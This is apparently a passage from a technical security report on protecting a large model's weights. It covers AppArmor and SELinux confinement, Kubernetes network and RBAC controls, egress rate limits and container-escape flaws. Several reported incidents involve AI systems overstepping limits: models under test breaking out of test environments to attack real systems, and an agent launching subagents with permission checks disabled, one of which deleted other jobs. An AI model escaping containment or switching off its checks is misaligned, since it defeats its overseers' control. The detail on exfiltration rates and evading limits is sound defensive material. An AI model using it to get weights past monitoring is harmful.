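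Complain mode can still block some actions. According to AppArmor's manual, explicit denials may apply even in this mode, depending on the kernel and on how the administrator compiled the profile. Ordinary permissions and no-new-privileges also remain in force. A trial run in complain mode can therefore fail for reasons other than missing rules, so the operator should check the mode and the log together.

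### The trouble with naming files by path

When AppArmor's developers proposed it for the Linux kernel in 2006, the main objection was that its rules identify files by path, and a file can have more than one path. LWN's *The AppArmor debate begins* gives the example of `/etc/shadow`, which holds users' password hashes. If an attacker can create another name for the file, a rule about `/etc/shadow` may not apply.

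Joshua Brindle argues in *Security Anti-Pattern* (2006) that hard links, mounts and namespaces can all give a file extra names, and that these names can change while the system is running. Reading the profile alone therefore does not show who can access a file, because access also depends on the state of the filesystem.

An LWN reader replied that AppArmor refuses unlisted paths anyway, so a new name helps an attacker only if it matches a rule that allows access. Others pointed out that many programs need broad rules, for instance for temporary files. The example also has a broad rule that allows writes under `/tmp`, so if the same volume also appeared at `/tmp/models`, AppArmor wouldn't stop the server from writing to the weights there.

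An intruder in the server would find it hard to create that second name, because the profile forbids mounting and a hard link cannot cross volumes. Where hard links are possible, AppArmor can require that the new name grants no more access than the old one. For example, if a profile only allows reading `/file1`, the program cannot create a writable link to it. A second name is more likely to come from an administrator who mounts the volume twice, perhaps to let a second container in the pod prepare files. A review of the profile should therefore include the pod's list of mounts.

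Container profiles often add another weakness by enabling the option `attach_disconnected`. A process can hold an open file that has no path in the container, for example because another process opened it elsewhere. AppArmor calls such files disconnected, and the option treats their paths as if they began at the container's root, so they may match rules for unrelated files. AppArmor's manual calls the option unsafe and intended for debugging and developing profiles, yet the sample profiles from both Docker and Kubernetes enable it. The example in this report omits it. If the log shows that the server needs disconnected files, the operator can use `attach_disconnected.path` to place them under a separate directory and write narrow rules for that directory.

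Path rules also have advantages. They work on NFS and other filesystems regardless of label support, and they cover a new version of the model as soon as the release process copies it to `/models`.

### Flaws in AppArmor's own code

AppArmor runs inside the kernel, so a mistake in its code can be worse than a missing rule. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) describes nine flaws that researchers at the security company Qualys found in AppArmor. Administrators load and remove profiles through special files under `/sys/kernel/security/apparmor`, and some of the flaws let an ordinary user on the host trick a privileged program, such as sudo, into writing to these files. The user could then remove a service's profile or load one that blocked all remote logins. Other flaws let a user crash the machine or become root.

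The vulnerable code dates from 2017. Abbasi estimates that over 12.6 million systems are affected, based on data from Qualys's own asset-management product. He stresses that the flaws are in AppArmor's code and do not discredit mandatory access control itself. Eleven kernel patches fix them.

An intruder inside the example's pod should find these flaws harder to exploit than a user logged in to the node would. The custom profile gives no access to the special files, the default profiles explicitly forbid it, and no-new-privileges stops sudo from gaining root's rights. On an unpatched node, though, another tenant whose pod runs without AppArmor might still remove the model server's profile.

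Abbasi also warns that upgrading or restarting AppArmor can unload profiles and leave programs unconfined without alerting anyone. Kubernetes checks for the profile when a container starts, but a model server may then run for weeks, so operators should monitor `/proc/1/attr/current` while it runs. Even a correct profile may not contain an attack that exploits kernel or runtime vulnerabilities, such as the Copy Fail and runc flaws.

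### How SELinux uses types

SELinux attaches a label to every process and file. Its rules refer to these labels, so a file has the same protection whichever path a process uses to open it. A label consists of a user, a role, a type and a level, but most rules use only the type.

Red Hat's standard example is a web server running with the type `httpd_t`. One rule lets it read files with the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, the normal type for web pages. A database's files have the type `mysqld_db_t`, and no rule lets `httpd_t` read those. Someone who takes over the web server therefore cannot read the database's files, even if the files' ordinary permissions would allow it. SELinux calls this type enforcement, and like AppArmor it refuses any access that no rule allows.

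On RHEL, containers normally run as `container_t`, and the files they use have the type `container_file_t`. The host's own files have other types, most of which `container_t` cannot write, so the node has some protection from a process that escapes its container but keeps its label. However, the standard policy lets `container_t` read and write `container_file_t`, so it does little to protect the model from its own server.

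An administrator can close this gap with two new types. The central rules would look like this:

```
allow model_server_t model_weights_t:dir  { getattr open read search };
allow model_server_t model_weights_t:file { getattr open read map };
```

The `map` permission lets the server map a file into memory, a common way to load weights. The rules grant no permission to write, delete or relabel the weights, so the server can't do so even as root. A complete policy would need many more rules, for program files, scratch space and the network.

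GPU devices need additional rules or settings. On RHEL, all of NVIDIA's device files normally share one type with other graphics devices, so a type rule cannot distinguish `/dev/nvidia0` from `/dev/nvidia1`. The cgroup has to control access to each device, as it does with AppArmor. Some published commands give containers GPU access by turning off SELinux labelling for the whole container, which removes all the protection described here. Allowing containers to use graphics devices is a much smaller exception.

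### How categories separate containers

If all containers run as `container_t`, types cannot keep one tenant's container from accessing another's files. SELinux separates them with categories, which are part of the level and are named `c0` to `c1023`. The container runtime picks two at random for each pod and labels the pod's private files with the same pair. A process can open a file only if it has every category on the file's label.

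| Object | Type and level |
|---|---|
| Model server | `container_t:s0:c12,c847` |
| Weights | `container_file_t:s0:c12,c847` |
| Another tenant's pod | `container_t:s0:c301,c562` |

The other tenant's pod has the right type to read the weights but lacks both categories, so SELinux denies access. It would also deny access to a pod with `c12` and `c301`, because that pod lacks `c847`. The category check matters when another barrier has failed, for instance if a misconfigured mount exposes the node's model directory to the wrong pod.

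With 1,024 categories there are 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 possible pairs. A runtime can avoid using the same pair twice on its own node, but it has no record of the pairs in use on other nodes. In a cluster of 1,000 pods, the chance that at least two share a pair is about 60 percent. Most shared pairs are harmless because the pods are on different machines and use different files. They matter on network storage that many nodes can mount, so categories should not be the only separation between tenants there.

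### Weights that many pods share

Per-pod categories work when each pod has its own files. But a company that serves the 70-billion-parameter model from several pods on one node would rather keep a single 140 GB copy there. Each pod gets a different pair of categories, and a file can have only one label, so the copy can match only one pod.

Under SELinux, which containers can open the files on a volume depends on how the runtime labels them. In Docker and similar tools, the mount option `:Z` labels every file with the new container's own categories. If a second server mounts the same volume with `:Z`, the runtime relabels the files, and the first server can no longer open them. The option `:z` applies a label without categories, so SELinux lets every ordinary container use the files, and only the mounts and file permissions keep other tenants out.

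Relabelling changes only the label that the filesystem stores with each file, so the time it takes depends on the number of files, not their size. Thirty large files take almost no time, but a cache of millions of small ones can delay a pod considerably. The new labels remain after the container stops. Kubernetes also relabels many volumes when a pod starts, but it may skip those that the pod declares read-only, so an operator should check the labels with `ls -Z`.

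Administrators can choose between several labels for shared weights:

| Label on the weights | Other pods that SELinux would let read them | Can the server write to them? |
|---|---|---|
| `container_file_t`, no categories | Every ordinary container | Yes |
| `container_file_t` with a fixed pair, set for all the model's pods | Any pod that requests the same pair | Yes |
| `container_ro_file_t` with the same fixed pair | Any pod that requests the same pair | No |
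| A custom type such as `model_weights_t` | Only pods with a type that the policy names | Only if the policy allows it |

For the example, `container_ro_file_t` with a fixed pair is a reasonable choice. The standard policy includes this type for files that containers may read but not change. The operator sets the pair in the pod specification with `seLinuxOptions.level`, but another tenant could put the same pair in their specification. The Pod Security Standards restrict a pod's SELinux type, user and role, but not its level, so the cluster needs a separate admission rule that reserves the pair.

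A custom type avoids this weakness, but Baseline and Restricted accept only a short list of standard types, so a pod that runs as `model_server_t` fails both. The administrator would have to exempt the pod and enforce the remaining checks another way.

Some filesystems cannot store a label for each file. An LWN reader noted in the 2006 debate that an administrator can instead give a whole mounted NFS share a single label. This works for a share that contains only one model, but if it contains several customers' models, SELinux cannot apply different rules to each.

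### A test of SELinux on a small model

ADMIN's *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (2025) describes an experiment on RHEL 9. The experimenters served ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, through Flask, a Python tool for building web services. They then simulated four attacks: changing the model file, running an unauthorised workload, stealing files and tampering with directories.

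The researchers tried each attack with SELinux in permissive mode and in enforcing mode. Permissive mode logs the actions SELinux would have blocked but still allows them, so only the ordinary permissions protected the model in that mode. Their policies used labels such as `staff_u`, a restricted kind of user account, and `public_content_t`, a type for files that several network services may read. According to the article, the tests showed that SELinux can block unauthorised access, modification and exploitation of computing resources.

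That conclusion is plausible, because SELinux refuses whatever the policy does not allow. However, such a comparison mainly tests whether the policy suits the chosen attacks. Enforcing mode will make a large difference if the model file's ordinary permissions let the attacker write to it, but the attack may fail in both modes if only the release process can write to it. The `public_content_t` type also protects better against changes than against theft, because the standard policy lets web and file-sharing services read files of that type.

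A test with four known attacks also cannot show how a policy would perform against an attacker who adapts to it or a kernel exploit that disables SELinux, or whether the policy would break a larger server with several GPUs. Results from attacks by outside processes do not apply to a compromised server that copies the weights it is allowed to read.

Red Hat does not recommend running a whole production system in permissive mode, but an administrator can test `model_server_t` by making only that type permissive while SELinux still enforces the rules for everything else on the node. Red Hat strongly discourages disabling SELinux, because the system then stops labelling new files and SELinux is difficult to re-enable.

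### Generating rules from observed behaviour

Operators rarely know every file that a model server uses, so they often have a tool draft the rules. For AppArmor, they run the server in complain mode, then run `aa-logprof`, which reads the log and proposes a rule for each operation that the profile did not cover. For SELinux, `audit2allow` turns logged denials into rules.

The tool udica reads the mounts, ports and capabilities in a container's configuration, writes an SELinux policy that allows them, and can then add rules from logged denials. The Security Profiles Operator can record a running pod's behavior in a cluster and distribute the finished profile.

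A profile recorded during a test covers only what the server did in that test. A model server may behave differently when a GPU fails, when it writes a crash report, or when an unusual request makes it compile new code. Loading another adapter for a customer or updating the GPU driver may also require new files. If the profile lacks these paths, the server fails, possibly while it is already handling another fault. Operators should therefore record a cold start, a crash and restart, a full load, and every optional feature they intend to use.

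The opposite mistake is to allow too much. In the discussion on LWN, James Morris, an SELinux developer, pointed to an AppArmor profile that let the Thunderbird mail program switch to other user accounts. AppArmor's lead designer could not say why a mail program needed this right, which was in the profile because the learning mode had recorded Thunderbird using it. Another participant replied that the SELinux policy for Thunderbird, written and revised by hand, did not include this right.

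The participants were rivals, and one mail program is weak evidence about generated policies in general. Still, the example shows how an unnecessary right gets into a profile when nobody asks why the program uses it. Another objection in the discussion was that an administrator cannot be sure nobody is attacking the program during the recording. If a malicious model file sends data to an outside server while the tool is recording, the tool will propose a rule that allows the connection.

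The operator should therefore make the first recording on an isolated machine, with an image and a model that the company trusts. A person should then review each rule and write the ones for the weights, the GPUs and mounting by hand. Next, the operator can run one production pod in complain or permissive mode, with the weights still mounted read-only, and switch to enforcement once the log has stayed clean long enough to cover the server's rarer tasks. Every new version of the server needs at least a short repeat of this process.

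### The cost in speed

In 2007, AppArmor's supporters claimed on the Linux kernel mailing list that it slowed programs down by a single-digit percentage. They also acknowledged that matching paths takes longer than comparing labels. Red Hat explains that SELinux saves further time by caching its decisions. The 2007 claim comes from advocates and predates GPU serving, so it is a weak guide to how much AppArmor would slow a model server today.

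The overhead for a model server is probably much smaller. AppArmor and SELinux do most of their checking when a program opens a file, and can reuse the result for later reads unless the rules or labels have changed. If the example's server opened 5,000 files at startup and each check took ten microseconds, the checks would take 50 milliseconds in total, compared with 28 seconds to read 140 GB of weights at 5 GB per second. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server spends most of its time on calculations that involve no file access.

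This is an estimate, which an operator can check by comparing loading time and tokens per second with the profile on and off. If the server is noticeably slower, a likely cause is heavy logging, for example from a profile left in complain mode that records thousands of operations a minute.

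## Limits on network traffic, credentials and administrators

The AppArmor and SELinux rules for the 70-billion-parameter model stop the server from changing the weights, but they have to let it read them. The AppArmor profile also allows TCP connections to any address. An intruder who runs code in the server can therefore read the 140 GB weights file and send it to their own computer without breaking any file rule. To prevent this, the company has to limit where the server can connect and how fast it can send data. It also has to limit who can download the file from storage or start a pod that mounts it, because an intruder with those rights doesn't need to attack the server.

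### Denying traffic by default

By default, Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod, and usually to the internet. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to Google's managed Kubernetes service, recommends denying traffic between pods, between namespaces and out to the internet, then allowing only the connections each application needs. Administrators do this with network policies. Once any policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, the pod can open only the connections a policy allows.

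For the example, the company could put the model in its own Kubernetes namespace, label the pod `app: model-70b` and apply two policies:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: model-70b
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Ingress", "Egress"]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: gateway-to-model
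  namespace: model-70b
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-70b
  policyTypes: ["Ingress"]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The `deny-all` policy blocks incoming and outgoing connections for every pod in the namespace. The `gateway-to-model` policy lets the gateway, which receives customers' requests, connect to the server on port 8000. The server can reply because a policy that allows a connection also allows the replies. It doesn't need to open any connections itself, since the node mounts the weights and all four GPUs are in one machine.

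A server that downloads adapters or other files while running needs an allowlist of destinations. Network policies identify destinations by pod label or IP address, not by domain name, and customers of a cloud object store normally share its addresses, so a rule that lets the server reach the company's storage will also let it reach an intruder's account on the same service. Google addresses this with a service perimeter, a boundary around a company's cloud resources that is meant to keep data inside even if an attacker has stolen valid credentials. An intruder can also send data out by encoding it in the domain names that the server looks up, so a server that needs no lookups should not have access to DNS.

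Most cloud machines can also reach a metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, which provides settings and temporary credentials for the machine's account. If a pod can reach it too, an intruder in the pod may obtain the node's credentials and download models from the registry. The `deny-all` policy should block this address, but an operator who later allows a broad range of addresses has to exclude it explicitly. Testing the block from inside the pod is worthwhile because network plugins differ in how they treat traffic to services on the node.

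The other rules need testing too, because Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the cluster's network plugin ignores it. Policies are also additive, so a colleague's broad rule in the same namespace can allow outbound traffic that `deny-all` had blocked. Policies usually don't apply to pods on the host's network, and anyone with root on the node can remove the rules. A firewall outside the nodes should therefore repeat the most important restrictions.

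Allowing even one network route out of a test environment can be unsafe. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, their test environment had only one permitted route to the outside, but this restriction failed to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment gave them internet access.

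### Servers open to the internet

Internet surveys suggest that many operators never restrict incoming connections. Ollama, a popular tool for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting can open it to everyone. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, which scans the internet, looked for servers running Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 open hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) covered the findings in January.

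The headline number overstates how many servers were open at any one time. About 36 percent of the hosts appeared only once, and a persistent core of 23,000 generated most of the activity. Some hosts may also have been honeypots, decoys that record attacks. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier search, found about 10,600 Ollama services after excluding machines with more than 45 open services as likely decoys. Most hosts in the larger survey ran small public models, so their owners risked losing computing power more than secret weights. A private model on such a server would be in more danger, because Ollama's interface can delete models and upload them to a registry.

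Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* describes four scans by the security company Lava between March and May 2026. Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing data from NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, without requiring a password. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations, and their data covered over 12,000 GPUs worth an estimated $100 million, including each GPU's model, workload and errors. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages, which attackers could flood with requests until the monitoring tool crashed. NVIDIA has since turned these pages off by default.

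This data helps attackers choose a target, although it contains no weights. Lava also found 12,096 hosts publishing data about their fast network cards through Node Exporter, a general monitoring tool, and some of these hosts revealed their kernel version. An attacker can look up which known flaws affect that version, including flaws that allow a container escape. Node Exporter often runs on the host's network, where a Kubernetes network policy would not protect it. Lava advises making monitoring tools listen only on private addresses and putting a firewall in front of them.

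### How long it takes to copy the weights

Even after closing every unnecessary connection, the company has to let answers out. It can still limit how fast data leaves, because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. The time a thief needs is

time = size / rate

Copying the 140 GB file takes about 19 minutes at 1 Gbit/s and 13 days at 1 Mbit/s. The 35 GB four-bit copy takes a quarter of the time.

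| Outgoing rate | Full copy, 140 GB | Four-bit copy, 35 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 3 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 31 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 13 days | 3 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 130 days | 32 days |

RAND's advice to plan for the four-bit copy looks sound, because 72 percent of the formats SentinelLABS saw on open Ollama servers were four-bit and 19 percent were 16-bit.

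The lowest practical limit depends on how much the server has to send. Suppose the four GPUs produce 2,000 tokens per second in total, at about four bytes each. The text alone then needs only 64 kbit/s, and at that rate the four-bit copy would take seven weeks to send out. But model servers often send each token in a separate message, with perhaps 250 bytes of formatting around it. This raises the traffic to about 4 Mbit/s, at which the four-bit copy would take only 19 hours. An operator could set a much lower limit without slowing customers down by compressing the messages or putting several tokens in each.

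With some network plugins, an operator can limit each pod's outbound bandwidth by adding the annotation `kubernetes.io/egress-bandwidth` to its specification. The node enforces this limit, so an intruder with root on the node can remove it. A limit at the gateway or on a separate firewall still applies if the node is compromised.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limited outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights. The limits are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for its more capable models, and security systems can block traffic that looks like theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and describes them as more experimental than the company's other new controls. In its announcement, Anthropic said it expected to lower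 the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's infrastructure would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report that they made copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, states that they remained among ten listed security controls, but that Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which. Anthropic's public descriptions of the limits give no rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. At 1 Mbit/s, for instance, copying a 2 TB model would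 take about six months.

Anthropic may eventually move its weights to isolated networks, though in May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, by 19 October it had built prototypes without matching physical security to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run models for inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Answers would still have to leave such an environment, so limits on outgoing data would remain useful.

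### Ways around a rate limit

A patient thief can stay below the limit and keep copying data until someone notices the intrusion. If the company raises an alarm only when a server sends an extra 10 GB in a day, a thief who takes 5 GB a day will have the four-bit copy in a week. The company should also track totals over months.

Thieves can also send data out by several routes at once. Using eight pods limited to 1 Mbit/s each, they could extract the four-bit copy in under ten hours instead of three days. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the environment, including backups, logs and monitoring data. It also has to cover transfers within the company, because a thief might first move the file to a machine with a faster connection. A network limit can't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk.

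Theft that looks like normal traffic is harder to detect. If the server usually sends 4 Mbit/s and this varies by a fifth from hour to hour, an extra 0.4 Mbit/s will not stand out, but it is enough to transfer the four-bit copy in eight days. The gateway could count the tokens in the answers it delivers and compare them with the bytes that left the server. This would expose a separate stream of stolen data, but not weights that an intruder has disguised as answers.

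### Credentials that expire

An attacker with permission to download the weights from storage can bypass the server and its network rules. Programs traditionally get this permission through a key stored in a configuration file or a Kubernetes secret. Anyone who copies the key can use it, often from anywhere, until someone revokes it.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and got hold of an API key. With it, they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, as well as other models. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the models but not read the weights, which shows why it's worth keeping these permissions separate.

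A workload identity replaces the stored key with short-lived credentials. Kubernetes gives the pod a signed token that identifies the pod's service account, an account for programs. The cloud provider checks the signature and exchanges the token for a temporary credential with only the permissions the company has given this account. The credential often lasts about an hour, and a running program obtains new ones automatically.

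Short-lived credentials protect weights less than they protect most secrets, because a thief only has to copy the weights once. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could copy the 140 GB file three times in an hour. Where a credential works therefore matters too. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid, so that a thief can't use a stolen token to perform them from their own machine. It also blocks its systems from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

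The model server in the example needs no credentials, because the weights are already on a mounted volume. Kubernetes gives it a token anyway unless the operator adds `automountServiceAccountToken: false` to the specification. The release process needs an identity that can write to the model store, and the software that copies models to the nodes needs one that can only read from it. If the company encrypts the weights itself, it needs to limit permission to request the decryption key just as strictly.

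### Kubernetes permissions that give access to the weights

Kubernetes uses role-based access control (RBAC) to limit what people and programs can do. A role lists permitted actions, such as creating pods or reading secrets, and an administrator assigns it to an account, often for one namespace only. Several of these actions effectively let an account read the model weights, though none is labeled that way.

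| Permission | How it leads to the weights |
|---|---|
| Create pods, or deployments and jobs that create them | Start a new pod that mounts the `model-70b` volume |
| Execute commands in pods | Read `/models` from inside the running server |
| Add debugging containers to running pods | Mount the server's volume in the new container |
| Read or list secrets | Take any storage keys or access tokens kept there |
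| Create tokens for service accounts | Act as an account that can download the model |
| Create persistent volumes | Make a directory on the node available to a pod |
| Use the node proxy | Run commands in any pod on the node through the kubelet |

The right to create pods is the easiest to underestimate. A developer who has it can start an ordinary pod that passes the Restricted standard, mount the volume and copy the file. The `deny-all` policy would stop the new pod from sending the file out directly, but the developer could read it through a command session, or change the network policy if their role allows that.

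Many companies give developers the built-in Kubernetes role `edit`, which includes the rights to create pods, run commands in them and read secrets throughout a namespace. Anyone with this role in the model's namespace can therefore obtain the weights. The `view` role has none of these rights and is enough for most routine checks.

Monitoring software sometimes has permission to use the node proxy because it collects data from the kubelet. This permission is dangerous because commands sent through the proxy bypass admission control and the cluster's audit log.

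The company can reserve the model's namespace for the release process and a few administrators, who would request temporary rights when they need them. The command `kubectl auth can-i create pods -n model-70b --as alice` shows whether the user alice can create pods in that namespace. Google Cloud also recommends strict limits on node logins, where RBAC no longer applies.

### Two-person approval and logs

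Anthropic requires any employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief with one stolen account therefore still has to deceive or compromise another person. The permission expires automatically, so the security team has fewer active permissions to watch.

Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person reviews the request carefully. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that employees who reviewed commands from its Claude Code agent were weak at catching even thinly disguised harmful commands, probably because nearly every command they saw was harmless. Requests for access to weights are rarer and deserve more thought, but an administrator who approves twenty routine ones a week may stop reading the reasons given. Two employees working together can also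 get around the approval requirement.

Anthropic leaves "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3. It defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Their requests go through two-person approval, which makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that it will stop them.

A cloud provider's employees are insiders too. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the compute provider that hosts them. It also argues that Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to resisting corporate spies at those providers, and that it probably can't. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent protections, including safeguards against insiders. Outsiders cannot check how well these work, so the accusation remains unproven. But as long as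 the provider can read the machines' memory, the weights are no more secure than the provider.

Logs help the company discover misuse that its permissions allowed. Google Cloud recommends recording all access to model files in storage. The Kubernetes audit log can record who created a pod or opened a command session in one, but not what they typed in the session or which files they read. The company could block interactive sessions on the model server or record them with a separate tool. The company should send the logs to a system that the cluster's administrators cannot change, since the logs are meant to cover them too.

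An incident in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows how missing logs can make incidents harder to detect and explain. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

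Anthropic has set a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards central records of all its critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by people and models. A company with one model and a handful of administrators can start with a simpler rule, such as an alert whenever any person or program other than the release process starts a pod in the model's namespace or downloads more than a few gigabytes from the model store.

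## Container escapes and stronger isolation

A container escape gives an intruder access to the host or to other containers. An intruder who becomes root on the node that serves the 70-billion-parameter model can copy the weights and remove the node's limits on network traffic. Operators make some escapes possible, for example by running containers in privileged mode. Other escapes exploit flaws in the container runtime, the GPU tools or the kernel, and these can succeed even when the operator has configured the container correctly.

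### Three flaws in runc

runc sets up each container as root on the host, but many of the files it handles come from the container's image. If an attacker can swap one of these files between the moment runc checks it and the moment runc uses it, runc applies its root privileges to the wrong file.

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws of this kind. All three give access to files under `/proc`, which programs use to read and change kernel settings. Some of these settings affect the whole machine, so an intruder who can write to them can crash the host or take it over.

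The masking flaw is in the step that hides sensitive files from the container. runc covers each file with the container's own `/dev/null`, a device that discards anything written to it, but it did not check that `/dev/null` was still that device. If an attacker had replaced it with a link to a kernel setting, runc made that setting writable. The console flaw is the same mistake in the step that connects the container's terminal, `/dev/console`.

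The redirected-write flaw concerns files that runc writes. To apply an AppArmor profile or SELinux label, runc writes the profile name or label to a file under `/proc`. After a similar flaw in 2019, runc's developers added a check that the file was a real kernel file, but the check didn't confirm that it was the right one. In the simple form of the attack, the attacker redirects the write to a harmless file, and the container starts without its AppArmor or SELinux confinement. In the full form, the attacker redirects it to a dangerous setting. The developers already knew that the 2019 check was too weak and were working on a better one when other researchers reported the flaw.

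| Defence | Masking flaw (CVE-2025-31133) | Console flaw (CVE-2025-52565) | Redirected-write flaw (CVE-2025-52881) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default AppArmor profile | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop the full form |
| Default SELinux policy | Does not stop it | Should stop it | Does not stop the full form; may limit the simple one |
| User namespace that excludes the host's root | Stops it | Stops it | Not a listed defence |
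| Ordinary user with no-new-privileges | Stops it | Stops it | Not a listed defence |
| Rootless runtime | Should stop it | Should stop it | Blocks most of the writes |
| Updated runc | Fixes it | Fixes it | Fixes it |

AppArmor and SELinux give opposite results for the masking and console flaws because AppArmor checks paths and SELinux checks labels. With the masking flaw, the dangerous file appears at a path where the default AppArmor profile forbids writing, but SELinux does not help because runc gives the file the container's own label. With the console flaw, the file appears at `/dev/console`, which the AppArmor profile lets containers use, but the file keeps its original label, so SELinux should refuse the write. An attacker who also exploits the redirected-write flaw can get past both modules by preventing the profile or label from taking effect.

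User namespaces and ordinary accounts stop the masking and console flaws because only the host's root can write to these kernel files. Sarai does not list them as defences against redirected writes, probably because runc does that writing and normally runs as root, whichever account the container uses. A rootless runtime has fewer privileges to misuse. Its entries for the masking and console flaws are inferred from rootless containers' use of a user namespace that excludes the host's root.

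In the example, the other tenants' settings matter more than the model server's, because a tenant would attack from a pod they control. The Restricted standard requires containers to run as an ordinary user or in a user namespace, so enforcing it for every tenant would have blocked the masking and console flaws before runc was updated. Only an updated runc (1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3) fixes all three flaws. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws.

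All three attacks need a container with custom mounts, so Sarai considers them impossible where operators run no untrusted images. He warns, however, that the instructions for building an image can also define such mounts. A cluster that only builds images for its customers is therefore exposed too. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, an intruder who escapes a container might take over the node's kubelet, then every pod on the node, and possibly the whole cluster.

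### A GPU tool that accepted settings from the image

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit also runs as root on the host when it adds GPUs to a container. *NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw in one of the toolkit's hooks (CVE-2025-23266) that Wiz researchers reported at a hacking contest in May 2025. The hook inherited environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts, from the container image. Hooks of this type do so unless the developer prevents it, and NVIDIA had not. Some variables determine which code a program loads, so a malicious image could make the hook run the attacker's code as root on the host.

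The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. It affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July 2025. Operators who could not upgrade to version 1.17.8 could turn off the hook. A year earlier, Wiz had reported a similar escape from the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132.

The pod's security settings would probably not have helped. Dropped capabilities, user namespaces and AppArmor profiles confine the processes in the container, but the hook runs outside it, before the server starts. The Pod Security Standards apply to the pod's specification, and the malicious setting is in the image, so a tenant's pod could meet the Restricted level and still take over the node.

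Keeping the node off the internet also doesn't prevent the attack, because the exploit is in the container image. An administrator can restrict tenants to approved images or schedule their GPU pods on nodes other than the model's. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier besides the container, such as virtualization. Wiz sells cloud security products, but two container escapes through the same toolkit in two years support its advice.

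### Copy Fail and the shared page cache

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in the Linux kernel that researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026. It lets a program change the kernel's cached copy of any file the program can read, even one it has no permission to write to.

The kernel lets ordinary programs use its encryption functions through a type of socket called AF_ALG. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that one of these functions used some of the memory it received as scratch space. When that memory was part of the page cache, the function overwrote the cached contents of a file. The flaw dates from 2017, when developers changed the encryption code to work on data in place.

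Each use of the flaw changes only four bytes, but an attacker can use it repeatedly. Copy Fail is unusually reliable because, unlike most kernel exploits, it does not depend on precise timing or on one kernel version. The exploit leaves the file on disk unchanged, and the altered copy disappears when the kernel drops it from the cache or the machine restarts.

Containers can share cached files even though they have separate directory trees. An image consists of layers, and the runtime stores each layer once per node, even if several images use it. Two unrelated servers built on the same Debian layer therefore read the same cached copy of its libraries. Normally, a container that writes to such a file gets a private copy first. Copy Fail bypasses this step, so an intruder in one pod can change a library that another pod then runs.

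Im points out that a tenant may need only permission to create pods to carry out the attack. If the tenant's pod shares a layer with the victim's and runs on the same node, Kubernetes namespaces and permissions do not protect the victim. Im also demonstrated an escape to the host through runc. After a 2019 flaw in runc, its developers gave each container a temporary copy of the program. To save memory, they later replaced the copies with a read-only view of the host's file, which Copy Fail could alter in the cache.

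User namespaces limit part of the damage. In *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an engineer who works on build servers for the GNOME desktop project ran the public exploit under rootless Podman, a container tool that does not run as root. The engineer reported that the exploit changed the cached file and gained root inside the container, but that this root account was an ordinary user on the host. The engineer added a day later that other containers using the same layers could still run the altered program.

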